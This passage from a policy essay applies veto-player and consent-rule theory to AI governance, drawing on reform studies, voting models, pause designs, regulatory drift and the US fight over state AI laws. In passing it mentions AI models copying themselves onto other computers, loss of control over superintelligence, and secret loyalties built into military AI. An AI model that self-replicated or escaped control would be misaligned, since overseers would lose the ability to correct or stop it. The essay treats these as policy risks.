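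So if compensation is cheap, vetoes could stop bad changes without stopping many good ones. The simple screening arithmetic ruled this out because the reformer in it could not improve an offer after learning that more people had to approve it.

Djankov and colleagues compared the model with 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. Overall, 71% of attempts succeeded, with rates of 84% in the richer half of countries and 51% in the poorer half. Richer countries also attempted more reforms. These results count against Olson's expectation that rich, stable societies become too rigid to change, at least in business regulation. However, each reform changed the rules less in richer countries.

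The number of veto points still mattered within countries. In the richer half, 95% of technological reforms, such as putting tax returns online, succeeded. These usually needed no new law, and about 80% of the reforms that did need one succeeded. Poorer countries often failed to carry out reforms even where few outsiders could object. Their executive branches stopped 16% of the reforms they had proposed themselves, compared with 3% in richer countries. For example, a finance ministry might propose a simpler tax system, and the tax authority might then refuse to introduce it.

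The data do not show that compensation explains the gap between rich and poor countries. Djankov and colleagues did not measure payments to losers, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate efficient compensation from anything else that makes reform easier, such as competent officials. They also counted repeated attempts at a reform as one success if it eventually passed. This makes the figures a poor measure of speed, because a country that needed five tries over ten years would look as successful as one that acted at once.

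Some losses are also hard to compensate. A government could pay an AI company for revenue it lost during a pause in training, but money would not easily make up for another government's loss of military strength. Compensation also requires people to trust that the payments will continue. If a mining region is promised twenty years of payments, the next government might cancel them after three. A veto over the budget would protect the region against that, so vetoes can sometimes make promises of compensation believable enough to persuade other veto players to agree.

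### Deciding whom to count

All these findings depend on how researchers count vetoes, and their methods differ. MacIntyre treated coalition parties as veto players. Henisz's index focuses on formal institutions, Hellman used the size of coalitions as a rough indicator, and Djankov and colleagues inferred the obstacles from the type of reform. Two studies can therefore disagree about the effect of veto players partly because they counted different actors.

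Ganghof (2003) reviewed veto player research and thought it had improved the understanding of political institutions but needed to handle three problems more systematically: identifying the veto players, deciding whether different kinds are equivalent, and establishing what each of them wants. For example, a president and a small coalition party may both be able to stop a bill, but the party may have to bring down its own government to do it.

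The freedom to choose who counts as a veto player is most dangerous when researchers already know the result. Suppose a country has a powerful president and a weak parliament, and its reforms stop halfway. On a constitutional count it has one veto player, so the theory seems to have failed. A researcher could make the theory fit again by adding the country's richest bankers as informal veto players. The bankers may have blocked the reforms, as Hellman's account suggests. But if the only evidence of their veto is that reform stopped, the explanation is circular and no case could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the list of veto players before looking at the outcome, or by finding separate evidence of a veto, such as a bill that the bankers are known to have stopped.

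*Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, a study of telecommunications in rich countries, found that the simple veto-player model explained the reforms poorly. A version that separated collective vetoes from competitive ones did much better. Collective vetoes belong to people who govern together, such as coalition partners, who share the blame if nothing happens. Competitive vetoes belong to separate institutions, such as a president and a legislature, which can blame each other. The distinction makes sense, but a model with more categories will usually fit the cases it was built on, so applying it to another industry would be a better test.

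### Tests that support Tsebelis

Tsebelis tested his theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. Because of the absorption rule, he considered the ideological distance between governing parties as well as their number. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer significant laws.

Lund University's *Hanna Bäck on governments' capacity to implement reform* describes a later and much larger dataset, which Bäck and her colleagues assembled from about 5,600 economic reform measures in 13 Western European countries. They found that a greater distance between the most extreme parties significantly reduced the ability to introduce reforms in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. The theory should work best in these cabinets because every party is indispensable.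 In a larger coalition, the others might be able to carry on without a party that objected.

These results are compatible with the evidence from post-communist countries. Gehlbach and Malesky pointed out that most earlier studies examined subjects such as taxation, trade and labour law, often in rich countries, where the players probably disagreed about which way policy should move. Tsebelis's prediction holds up well in those cases. It does worse where nearly everyone wants to leave the status quo and they mainly disagree about how far to go.

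AI policy includes both kinds of dispute. Amodei and the Trump administration disagree about whether frontier training should slow down at all, so each additional veto is likely to obstruct a slowdown. External auditing was different because the White House and the companies that signed the accord were all willing to move in the same direction.

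## The case for setting different consent rules for different decisions

A government can end an outside auditor's contract the next year, but it can't take back an AI model once thousands of strangers have copied it. Some people therefore think a society should require less agreement for decisions it can undo than for those it can't, instead of choosing between many vetoes and few for all decisions. Buterin's advice to protect a few key institutions very strongly and leave more freedom elsewhere is one version of this idea, though the economic argument behind it is older.

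### What consent costs

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They imagined a person choosing the rule before she knows which side she will be on in later disputes. She faces two costs.

External costs are the harm a person suffers when others take decisions against her interests. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that would harm her. Decision costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and rise steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only some of its members can turn to someone else if one demands too much, but when it needs all of them, each can hold out for most of the gain.

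*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a person choosing a decision rule should always choose unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making* argues that if only that time and effort mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule. In practice, she should choose the number of people who must agree so as to minimize the total of the time and effort spent deciding and the harm she expects from decisions made without her consent.

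Suppose k of ten parties must agree. Let the expected harm be (10 − k)² and the decision cost k². The table gives the total for several values of k, along with the totals if the harm triples because mistakes are permanent or if the decision cost triples because delay is dangerous.

| Parties who must agree | Original costs | Triple harm | Triple decision cost | Both tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
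| 2 | 68 | 196 | 76 | 204 |
| 3 | 58 | 156 | 76 | 174 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 7 | 58 | 76 | 156 | 174 |
| 8 | 68 | 76 | 196 | 204 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

The best number of parties to require is five at first. It rises to seven or eight when mistakes are permanent and falls to two or three when delay is dangerous. If the harm from mistakes and the decision cost both triple, it is five again. If the harm is a times as large and the decision cost b times as large, the total is lowest at k = 10a/(a + b), so only the ratio between them matters. Fast progress in AI could make mistakes harder to undo and delay more dangerous at the same time, so the speed of AI doesn't settle how many parties should have to agree.

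The table also shows why a society might want more than one rule. Suppose it faces one decision with triple the harm and another with triple the decision cost. If it requires five parties to agree on both, the total cost is 200. If it requires seven for the first and three for the second, the total is 152.

Buchanan and Tullock also proposed separate rules. They wanted near-unanimity for changes to established human and property rights, like the rule in some cities that a landowner can get an exception to the zoning rules only if nearly all the neighbouring owners agree. They wanted a lower requirement for most ordinary government activity, such as schooling and fire safety. They did not divide decisions by whether people could reverse them, and permanence matters in their framework only because it can increase the harm. A family whose house was confiscated would suffer badly even if the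 government returned it after ten years, whereas cutting down one tree in a large park is permanent but does little damage.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. They warned that it has little relevance to a society split into permanent groups, one of which already has the advantage. The companies that train the largest AI models know that a licensing law would apply to them, so they have reasons to argue for a particular consent rule now.

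### When voters can wait

People may also want more agreement before a permanent decision because they will know more later. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that can adopt a permanent project now or wait and vote on it again in a second period. In each period that the project is in place, every voter pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, and those who benefit receive 1. In the first period, voters know whether they would benefit in that period but not whether they would benefit in the second. In the main version of the model, each voter has a 50% chance of benefiting in each period, independently of other voters and of the other period. Voters cannot pay one another for support, and the same majority requirement applies in both periods.

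Suppose the group is large and the cost is 0.8, so a winner gains 0.2 and a loser loses 0.8. Under simple majority rule, a project the group postpones has about an even chance of passing tomorrow. A voter who benefits today gains 0.2 now and expects to lose 0.3 tomorrow, so adopting the project is worth −0.1 to her. Waiting is worse, at −0.15, because there is a 50% chance the others will adopt it anyway. She therefore votes for a project she expects to harm her. If the group needs a two-thirds majority, the project will almost certainly fail tomorrow. Waiting is then worth about 0 to her, so she votes against the project.

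The opposite happens with a good project. If the cost is 0.2, a voter who doesn't benefit today loses 0.2 now but expects to gain 0.3 tomorrow, so adopting the project is worth 0.1 to him. Under simple majority rule, waiting is worth 0.15, so he votes to postpone it. Under a two-thirds rule, waiting is worth almost nothing, and he accepts the project today.

Messner and Polborn prove that if every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best majority requirement is between 7/11 (about 64%) and roughly two-thirds. Simple majority would be best if the group had to decide once and for all, but when the group can wait, every other majority rule does better, including unanimity.

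This supports a high requirement for permanent decisions, but another of their results counts against a low one for reversible decisions. They added some probability that the group could repeal the project in the second period, with repeal requiring the same majority as adoption. With 51 voters, the best requirement rose from 34 votes if the group can never undo the project to 35 if there is about an even chance that it can. When repeal is easy and needs only a simple majority, people vote according to what they gain now. The group then adopts anything that benefits slightly more than half its members, however much the others lose. A higher requirement makes the first decision likely to last, so voters also consider what they will gain or lose later. In a large group, they then adopt only projects whose winners gain at least three times as much as the losers lose.

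The model leaves out much of what people fear about AI. No project in it can make a voter lose more than 1 in a period, so none can destroy the group. The model also fits poorly when people already know what they will want. Messner and Polborn find that the best requirement gets closer to a simple majority as voters' preferences become more stable. A company that expects to oppose training limits next year as strongly as it does now is closer to having stable preferences.

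They also consider letting the group set a different requirement for each period. The best requirement for the first period is then close to a simple majority if the group is large, and the best for the second is at least 7/11. But they doubt that a constitution could usually enforce different requirements, because people could present an old project as a new one to get the easier vote.

### Why groups abandon experiments

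People sometimes learn about a policy only by trying it. Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010) analyses a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which gives everyone the same known payoff, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. The members are identical at first, and each learns whether the risky option suits them only while the group is using it. The group can return to the safe option at any time, by simple majority or under a unanimity rule.

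Even though the experiment is reversible, the group stops it too early. Strulovici shows that society experiments less than any member would with control over all future decisions. Today's deciding voters know that the experiment may turn others into committed supporters, who could then outvote them.

In an example with invented numbers, three people are trying a new policy, and one has learned that she gains 4 from it. The other two each have a 50% chance of gaining 4 from it and a 50% chance of losing 10. If the trial continues, they will find out which, and a majority will then decide whether to keep the policy. Each undecided voter has a 50% chance of being a winner, in which case the policy stays and the voter gains 4. Each also has a 25% chance of being a loser while the other is a winner, in which case the policy stays and the voter loses 10. Continuing the trial is therefore worth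 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 to each of them, so they vote to end it. Yet the known winner has a 75% chance of keeping her gain of 4, so continuing would be worth 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 to the three of them together.

If keeping the policy required everyone's consent, neither undecided voter could be stuck with a loss. Each would have a 25% chance of gaining 4 and no chance of losing 10, so both would continue the trial. This does not make unanimity the best rule in general. It can also reduce experimentation, as Messner and Polborn note in their summary of the work, because a single disappointed member may end a trial that is going well for everyone else.

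Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simple version in a laboratory. Majority rule did better than the rule that theory recommended, which did not let the group vote partway through a trial. The theory may be too demanding for real people, who sometimes start a trial by mistake and need a chance to stop it.

This suggests that a government wanting to try out an AI system in its courts, for example, should think about more than getting permission to start. People will be more willing to accept a trial if they trust that nobody can later make it permanent without their agreement.

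### Preparing now and restricting later

In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate AI now, in ways that barely burden AI companies, and restrict the technology only if that proves necessary. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that its military uses will eventually make some government oversight unavoidable, and that governments need years to build institutions that could oversee it well.

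Their main proposals would help governments learn more and act more competently:

- **Information:** Companies would publish safety information that isn't sensitive and report the rest to the government. Under one abandoned American rule, they estimate, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would check what the companies reported, and the law would protect employees who disclosed a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law.
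- **Testing:** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, a legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much funding.
- **Hiring:** Governments would pay experts more, recruit them faster and perhaps keep a reserve corps of people from industry to call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock call this radical because they think governments should spend almost any amount of money on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth paying for if it had a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better. They are much more cautious about rules that could slow innovation, because regulations are hard to change. They also opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because Congress would have found it hard to repeal.

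They also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced R1 system. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold, while an agency could have updated its own definition much sooner.

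The plan would help governments detect a mistake and carry out a remedy, but it would do much less to help them agree on one. Congress would still have to pass most restrictive rules, and Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They do suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs. Congress could agree today, for example, that a company must stop deploying a model if government testers find that it can copy itself onto other computers. Legislators would then have consented before the emergency, and only the testers' finding would remain in dispute.

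Waiting also leaves companies free to do things that nobody can undo. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), people can copy them and run the model themselves. A later law could forbid using the model, but no government could be sure of finding every copy. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But for decisions like this one, it may be best to require agreement before the danger is obvious.

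### Powers for an emergency

An emergency power lets one official act without anyone else's consent. Writers on AI governance long treated such powers as a central concern, because the disasters they feared most, such as losing control of a superintelligence, would call for quick action by the executive. Winter and Bullock nevertheless decline to recommend wider emergency powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry for national defence.

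They explain why with a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which was still going on when they wrote. In their view, the government appeared to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for legal positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. The government took or threatened measures that included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. In a real emergency, people might want a president to be able to take these same measures immediately.

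The dispute shows that the speed that makes such powers valuable in an emergency also makes them useful for punishing a critic. In the arithmetic above, both the harm and the losses from delay are high, so neither gives a clear reason to let one person decide.

Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that their own proposals could also lead to abuse. They answer that reporting rules, model testing and better hiring give officials little power to hurt anyone, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. The first part is fairly convincing, because even an agency that is good at testing models can't shut down a company by testing them. The second part is weaker, because White House supervision is no protection when the White House is responsible for the abuse. Congress could step in, but a president can veto a law that limits the president's own powers.

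One of their proposals could also add to the problem they describe. To improve security at AI companies, they suggest that the government make compliance with its standards a condition of federal grants and contracts. That would avoid a new mandate, but it would give officials another reason to exclude a company they disliked. To limit abuse by governments, they separately suggest forbidding officials from using AI systems that fail tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. This could restore some of the informal vetoes that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear AI will remove, if the government cannot choose the tests.

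The other objection is that flexible rules are less democratic. Agencies can update a rule faster than Congress can, but voters have less control over them, and the Supreme Court has limited how much authority Congress can hand over. Winter and Bullock admit the tension but reply that an unprepared government might panic and take over AI development in a crash programme, which would be even less democratic. This is plausible and a good defence of testing and hiring. It is less persuasive for definitions, because an agency that decides which models count as "frontier" also decides whom the law binds. Winter and Bullock would have Congress delegate narrower authority, but the narrower it is, the sooner new technology could make it obsolete.

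### Permissions that expire

Another design makes a large decision temporary, so that people can agree to it without being bound forever. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have proposed Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications, as a model for a joint project to build AGI. Its founding members signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States more than half the votes, then negotiated permanent agreements that reduced the American share and took effect in 1973. Countries that would have refused permanent American control could accept it for a few years in return for a share in the system.

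The model works only if the weaker members can still bargain when the first agreement ends. Satellites gave the United States commercial and technical advantages, but other countries could still refuse to sign, or could plan their own systems. A country that led an AGI project for several years might gain so much military and economic power that it no longer needed the others' consent. To guard against this, the members could set an early date for renegotiation, or keep part of the computing hardware outside the leader's control until the agreement is renegotiated.

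Expiry clauses suit grants of power. *The Digital Gorilla*, for example, would let AI systems hold certain authority only until a set date. Expiry clauses are much less useful for protections. Suppose a law forbids companies from building secret loyalties into military AI, and four veto players must all renew it every two years. If each player independently has a 90% chance of agreeing each time, the law has a 66% chance of surviving one renewal but only a 28% chance of surviving three. Each player can also threaten to let the law lapse unless the others offer something in return. A legislature could avoid both problems by letting powers expire while keeping the protections against their misuse in place.

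### Pauses that a few can start

A temporary pause in training is a good candidate for a low consent requirement, because the company can resume work if the pause turns out to be unnecessary, whereas a disaster that the pause could have prevented might be permanent. The lowest requirement would let any one of several bodies order a pause.

Buchanan and Tullock considered a rule of this kind, under which any member of a group can order action on behalf of everyone. In their example, any resident can have the city repair a road at all the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets most of the benefit of the repair but pays little of the cost, so the city repairs too many roads. Similarly, a regulator that would be blamed for an accident but would lose nothing from a delay might order too many pauses.

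A slightly higher requirement can prevent most of this. Suppose ten bodies monitor a training run. Each independently has a 50% chance of recognising a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none.

| Bodies needed to start a pause | Chance of a pause when the danger is real | Chance of a pause when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 8.6% |
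| 3 | 94.5% | 1.2% |

Requiring a second body to agree lowers protection by one percentage point but removes more than three-quarters of the false alarms. The figures would be worse if all ten bodies relied on the same evidence, but they suggest that a pause can be easy to start without giving each body the power to order one alone.

The harder problem is how the pause ends. If two bodies can stop training for 14 days and keep renewing the pause, they can in effect impose a ban. Longer pauses could require more consent, so that two bodies could stop a run for 14 days, five could extend the pause to three months, and a longer one would need a law. But on the fifteenth day, the two bodies could still claim to have found a new danger and pause the run again. Messner and Polborn foresaw this problem with old projects presented as new ones. One way to handle it would be to limit the total number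 of pause days in a year.

### Vetoes at the point of transfer

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose vetoes at particular points in a technology's life to stop harmful military uses of AI research. They argue that ethics statements have failed because the people who write them have no authority to block anything. Their veto would apply when a university or company transfers research to someone else or puts it to use, but not to the research itself.

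A sample charter describes a university committee with three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, any member of the faculty or an outside community representative could ask for a review. The committee would have 30 days to decide and would publish its reasons. It could act only on triggers fixed in advance, such as the use of research in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers could appeal to a separate board, and the committee would review every veto once a year.

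These limits answer some common worries about vetoes, because the committee cannot block whatever it dislikes and a mistaken refusal need not last. But blocking a transfer takes five of the eight votes, so if the committee splits evenly, the transfer goes ahead. If the aim is to require broad agreement before an irreversible step, the transfer should instead need five or six votes in favour. Sahoo and colleagues insist that the communities most exposed to military AI should hold the veto, but the charter gives those communities' representatives only two votes.

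The proposal is also unclear about publication. Sahoo and colleagues say that researchers should remain free to publish, yet one of their examples has a committee review work before publication. This matters for AI because publishing a model's weights may end control over it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that an online repository cannot stop people from downloading a model, modifying it and passing it on. A veto that covers later sales but not the first release would come too late to prevent this.

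The case for different consent rules draws on precedents showing that institutions can sometimes block dangerous steps. Ethics boards can stop medical research on human subjects before it begins, and governments can refuse export licences for sensitive technology. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has held the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some people had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. But these controls have gaps. Ethics boards can't control how others use published findings, and North Korea left the nuclear treaty in 2003.

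The paper's mathematical model adds little to this evidence because it assumes the benefit of the veto. It assumes that responsibility weakens as more people share it, so that only about 13% is enforceable with six people in the chain, and that a veto raises this to 100%.

### Who decides what is irreversible

Someone has to decide which rule applies to each decision, and that choice can matter as much as the vote. Suppose permanent decisions need the consent of seven parties out of ten and urgent ones need three. A proposal with four supporters fails if it is classified as permanent and passes if it is classified as urgent, so whoever classifies it determines the result.

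| Design | Who decides which rule applies | How they could misuse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Larger majority for permanent projects | Whoever interprets the constitution | Treat a permanent project as a temporary one |
| Preparing now, restricting later | Legislators and the agencies they authorise | Keep waiting while companies take irreversible steps |
| Emergency powers | The executive | Call a disagreement an emergency |
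| Expiry clauses | The people who write the agreement | Set a date so distant that the decision is permanent in practice |
| Short pauses | The bodies that can start one | Start a new pause whenever the last one ends |
| Vetoes on transfer | A committee applying fixed triggers | Read the triggers narrowly when a partner offers money |

Messner and Polborn considered letting the required majority depend on the kind of project but set the idea aside, because people would inevitably argue about which kind each project was. The ten-party example shows roughly how much such mistakes would matter. The right rule gives a loss of 76 and the wrong one a loss of 156, while a single rule of five parties gives a loss of 100 either way. Separate rules are therefore better only if people choose the wrong one less than 30% of the time. Staying below 30% may be harder than it sounds, because the errors would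 not be random. Supporters of a doubtful proposal would always have a reason to call it urgent or easy to reverse.

People can also honestly disagree about whether a decision is reversible. Someone who fears an accident may see a six-month halt to training as easy to reverse, because the company can restart at any time. Someone who fears that China will take the lead may see the same halt as irreversible, because the United States might never catch up. Both could be right, because they are judging different consequences.

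One remedy is to treat every decision as permanent unless seven of the ten parties agree that it isn't. This would stop a small group from getting an easier vote by calling a decision reversible, but in an emergency it would bring back the delay that the lower requirement was meant to avoid. Another remedy is to agree in advance on a list of irreversible decisions. Obvious entries would include releasing a powerful model's weights and giving an AI system irrevocable command of weapons. But the cost threshold in SB 1047 became outdated within months, and a list of dangerous acts could become outdated just as quickly. Letting an agency update the list would let it decide what is irreversible, while leaving updates to the legislature would subject each new entry to all the existing vetoes.

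## Whether deadlock keeps options open while AI advances

Whether deadlock keeps options open depends on what happens when nobody takes a decision. A council that cannot agree what to build on an empty field can still choose any plan a year later, but if it cannot agree how to repair a leaking dam, the leak grows and some repairs stop being possible. A veto over AI policy can lead to either situation, because it freezes the rules but doesn't stop companies from training new models.

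### A fixed rule with changing results

A law can weaken even while a veto protects it, because changing circumstances can alter the effect of a fixed rule. This is called drift. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures the public's protection from frontier AI accidents. A law requires companies to test any model they train with more than a set amount of computing power, which puts protection at 60. Two veto players must agree to any change. One wants 50, because it thinks more protection would slow useful work, and the other wants 80. The first would block a stricter law and the second a looser one, so the law stays as it is.

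Better training methods then let companies build equally capable models with less computing power. Fewer dangerous models cross the law's threshold, so protection falls to 52 even though the law hasn't changed. The player at 80 now wants a stricter law even more, but the player at 50 has almost exactly the level of protection it wanted.

| Protection under the unchanged law | Distance from the player at 50 | Distance from the player at 80 | Levels that both would prefer |
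|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20 | None |
| 52 | 2 | 28 | None |
| 45 | 5 | 35 | Between 45 and 55 |
| 35 | 15 | 45 | Between 35 and 65 |

The law can't be strengthened until the more contented player is worse off too, which happens only when protection falls below 50. Even then the correction is partial. At 45, the strictest law that could pass would raise protection to just under 55, which is less than the public had at the start. The player at 80 could veto any attempt to weaken the law throughout, but that veto couldn't stop the existing law from protecting people less as AI advanced.

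If protection kept falling by 8 points a year and the players always passed the strictest law they could agree on, protection would soon fluctuate between 44 and 56, close to what the player at 50 wanted. A third veto player at 35 would make the first wait longer, because nothing could pass until protection fell below 35. If it fell to 30, the players could raise it no higher than 40.

The further protection falls, the more the players can agree to raise it. If it fell to 35, the original two players could agree to raise it to almost 65, more than the law first provided. Deadlock may then do little lasting harm, provided that a new law can restore the lost protection. But if a company published the weights of a dangerous model during the deadlock, perhaps no level above 48 would still be achievable, and the players would have fewer outcomes to choose from even though they kept their vetoes.

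Drift can also increase protection. If AI made software much easier to defend, the level might rise from 60 to 70 without a new law, and the player who prefers 80 would gain from the deadlock.

### People who gain when a rule decays

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses drift to explain why American social programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, even though most survived the 1980s and 1990s with their rules largely intact. Jobs had become less secure, and more families had a single parent. He argues that much of this drift was deliberate. Opponents of a popular programme could not abolish it, but they could block the changes that would have kept it effective.

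One of his examples is a 1974 federal law on pensions and other workplace benefits. Until then, only the states had regulated private health insurance. A seemingly minor clause exempted health plans that employers financed directly, and companies rushed to set up such plans to escape state rules and avoid sharing medical risks with other firms. When states later tried to extend health coverage, the clause obstructed them. The companies only had to stop Congress from revising it, which they did fairly easily. Hacker attributes this to their lobbying strength, the complexity of the subject and the bias of American institutions towards the status quo, so vetoes were only part of the cause.

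The political scientist Henry Farrell thought this should worry people who rely on vetoes for protection. In *Layering and Drift* (Farrell, 2005), he warned that the American left was sometimes too confident that programmes such as Social Security would last. America's many veto points make such programmes very hard to abolish, but Hacker's examples show that a programme can survive yet protect people less.

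Hacker expects drift when a policy is hard to replace and leaves little room for reinterpretation. When officials have more discretion, people can use an existing policy for new purposes without passing a new law. A number written into a statute leaves officials almost no discretion. The FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill in the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That number could become outdated, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 did.

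### Handing the adjustment to an agency

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) extends Krehbiel's earlier model of gridlock to a world that changes. In the new model, a policy's result is the policy plus a shift caused by outside events. Legislators control only the policy, and changing it takes the consent of a pivotal member on each side. If events move the result but leave it between those two members' ideal points, the law stays the same while its results keep changing.

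Legislators who cannot agree on a new law may still agree to let an agency adjust the policy for them. Suppose a law produces a result of 60 this year, and events next year will move that result to 52 or 68 with equal probability. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the actual result and the result they most want.

| | Player at 50 | Player at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss this year at 60 | 100 | 400 |
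| Expected loss next year if the law stays fixed | 164 | 464 |
| Total with a fixed law | 264 | 864 |
| Total if an agency holds the result at 60 | 200 | 800 |

Both players do better with the agency, because a large move in the wrong direction hurts each of them more than an equal move in the right direction helps. They would both accept any agency that aimed for a result between about 59.2 and 61.5.

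The two players could not get the same benefit by promising to adjust the law themselves. If the result fell to 52, the player at 50 would be pleased and break the promise, and if it rose to 68, the player at 80 would break it. Once an agency has the power, however, either player can veto a law that would take it back, so the gridlock that stopped the players from acting now protects the agency's freedom to act.

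The bargain is less attractive if everyone knows which way events will move the result. Suppose AI progress is certain to lower the result to 52. Without an agency, the player at 50 expects to lose only 104 over the two years, so it would reject an agency that held the result at 60. Both players would still accept an agency that held it at 56, which would make part of the decline permanent. Once the result has fallen to 52 and nobody expects further change, the players have no reason to delegate. An agency with real power over AI rules is therefore easier to create early, which supports Winter and Bullock's advice to prepare before the need is obvious.

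The model optimistically assumes that the agency knows exactly how events have shifted the results of a policy and can offset the shift at once. Even so, Callander and Krehbiel find that the legislator who writes the bill will usually restrict the agency more than necessary, because the limits pull results towards what that legislator wants. This exposes everyone to larger swings in results. The model also leaves out the president's power to appoint the agency's head, which is a serious omission for AI policy because a president who opposed limits on training could appoint someone who would not enforce them.

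### Fifty states and no national rule

The United States has spent a year and a half deadlocked over whether states may make their own AI rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed to take federal money away from states that enforced AI laws over the next ten years. According to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, the provision was part of that summer's budget bill, and a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, proposed the amendment that removed it. The Senate passed her amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, so no single player vetoed something that the rest wanted. But by September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead", and the vote may have exaggerated the opposition.

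Later attempts to override state laws ran into ordinary vetoes. By March 2026, attempts to add an override to unrelated bills had failed twice, as PYMNTS reported in *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. The White House then published a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would have kept their general fraud and consumer protection laws and their say over where data centres go. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework, but AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that a law would need support from Senate Democrats.

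President Trump could act without Congress, but with less effect. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department's review had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. At the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the federal attempts to override state laws still consisted mainly of that order, the framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

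Meanwhile the states kept legislating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Texas now requires government agencies and health-care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Minnesota banned tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a judge to suspend the Minnesota law, but the judge refused and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

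Colorado shows how easily a state can change course. In 2024 it passed the country's first comprehensive AI law. In May 2026, weeks before that law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027 it will require companies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to an important decision against them, and to offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

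Colorado made this change without asking the federal government or any other state. But it abandoned its first experiment before there were any results, so nobody learned whether the impact assessments would have worked. It also acted under pressure, because xAI had sued and the Justice Department had joined the case in April, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The state adopted its final rules in November. xAI now has 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

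Federal pressure may also have stopped a bill in Utah, where the White House has no vote. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

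In Congress, the most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their proposal. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models. Both parts would lapse after three years unless renewed by Congress. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the limit on state power. The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, restricts states less. The only duties states could not add for developers are those on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

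Then the Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stay in force, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

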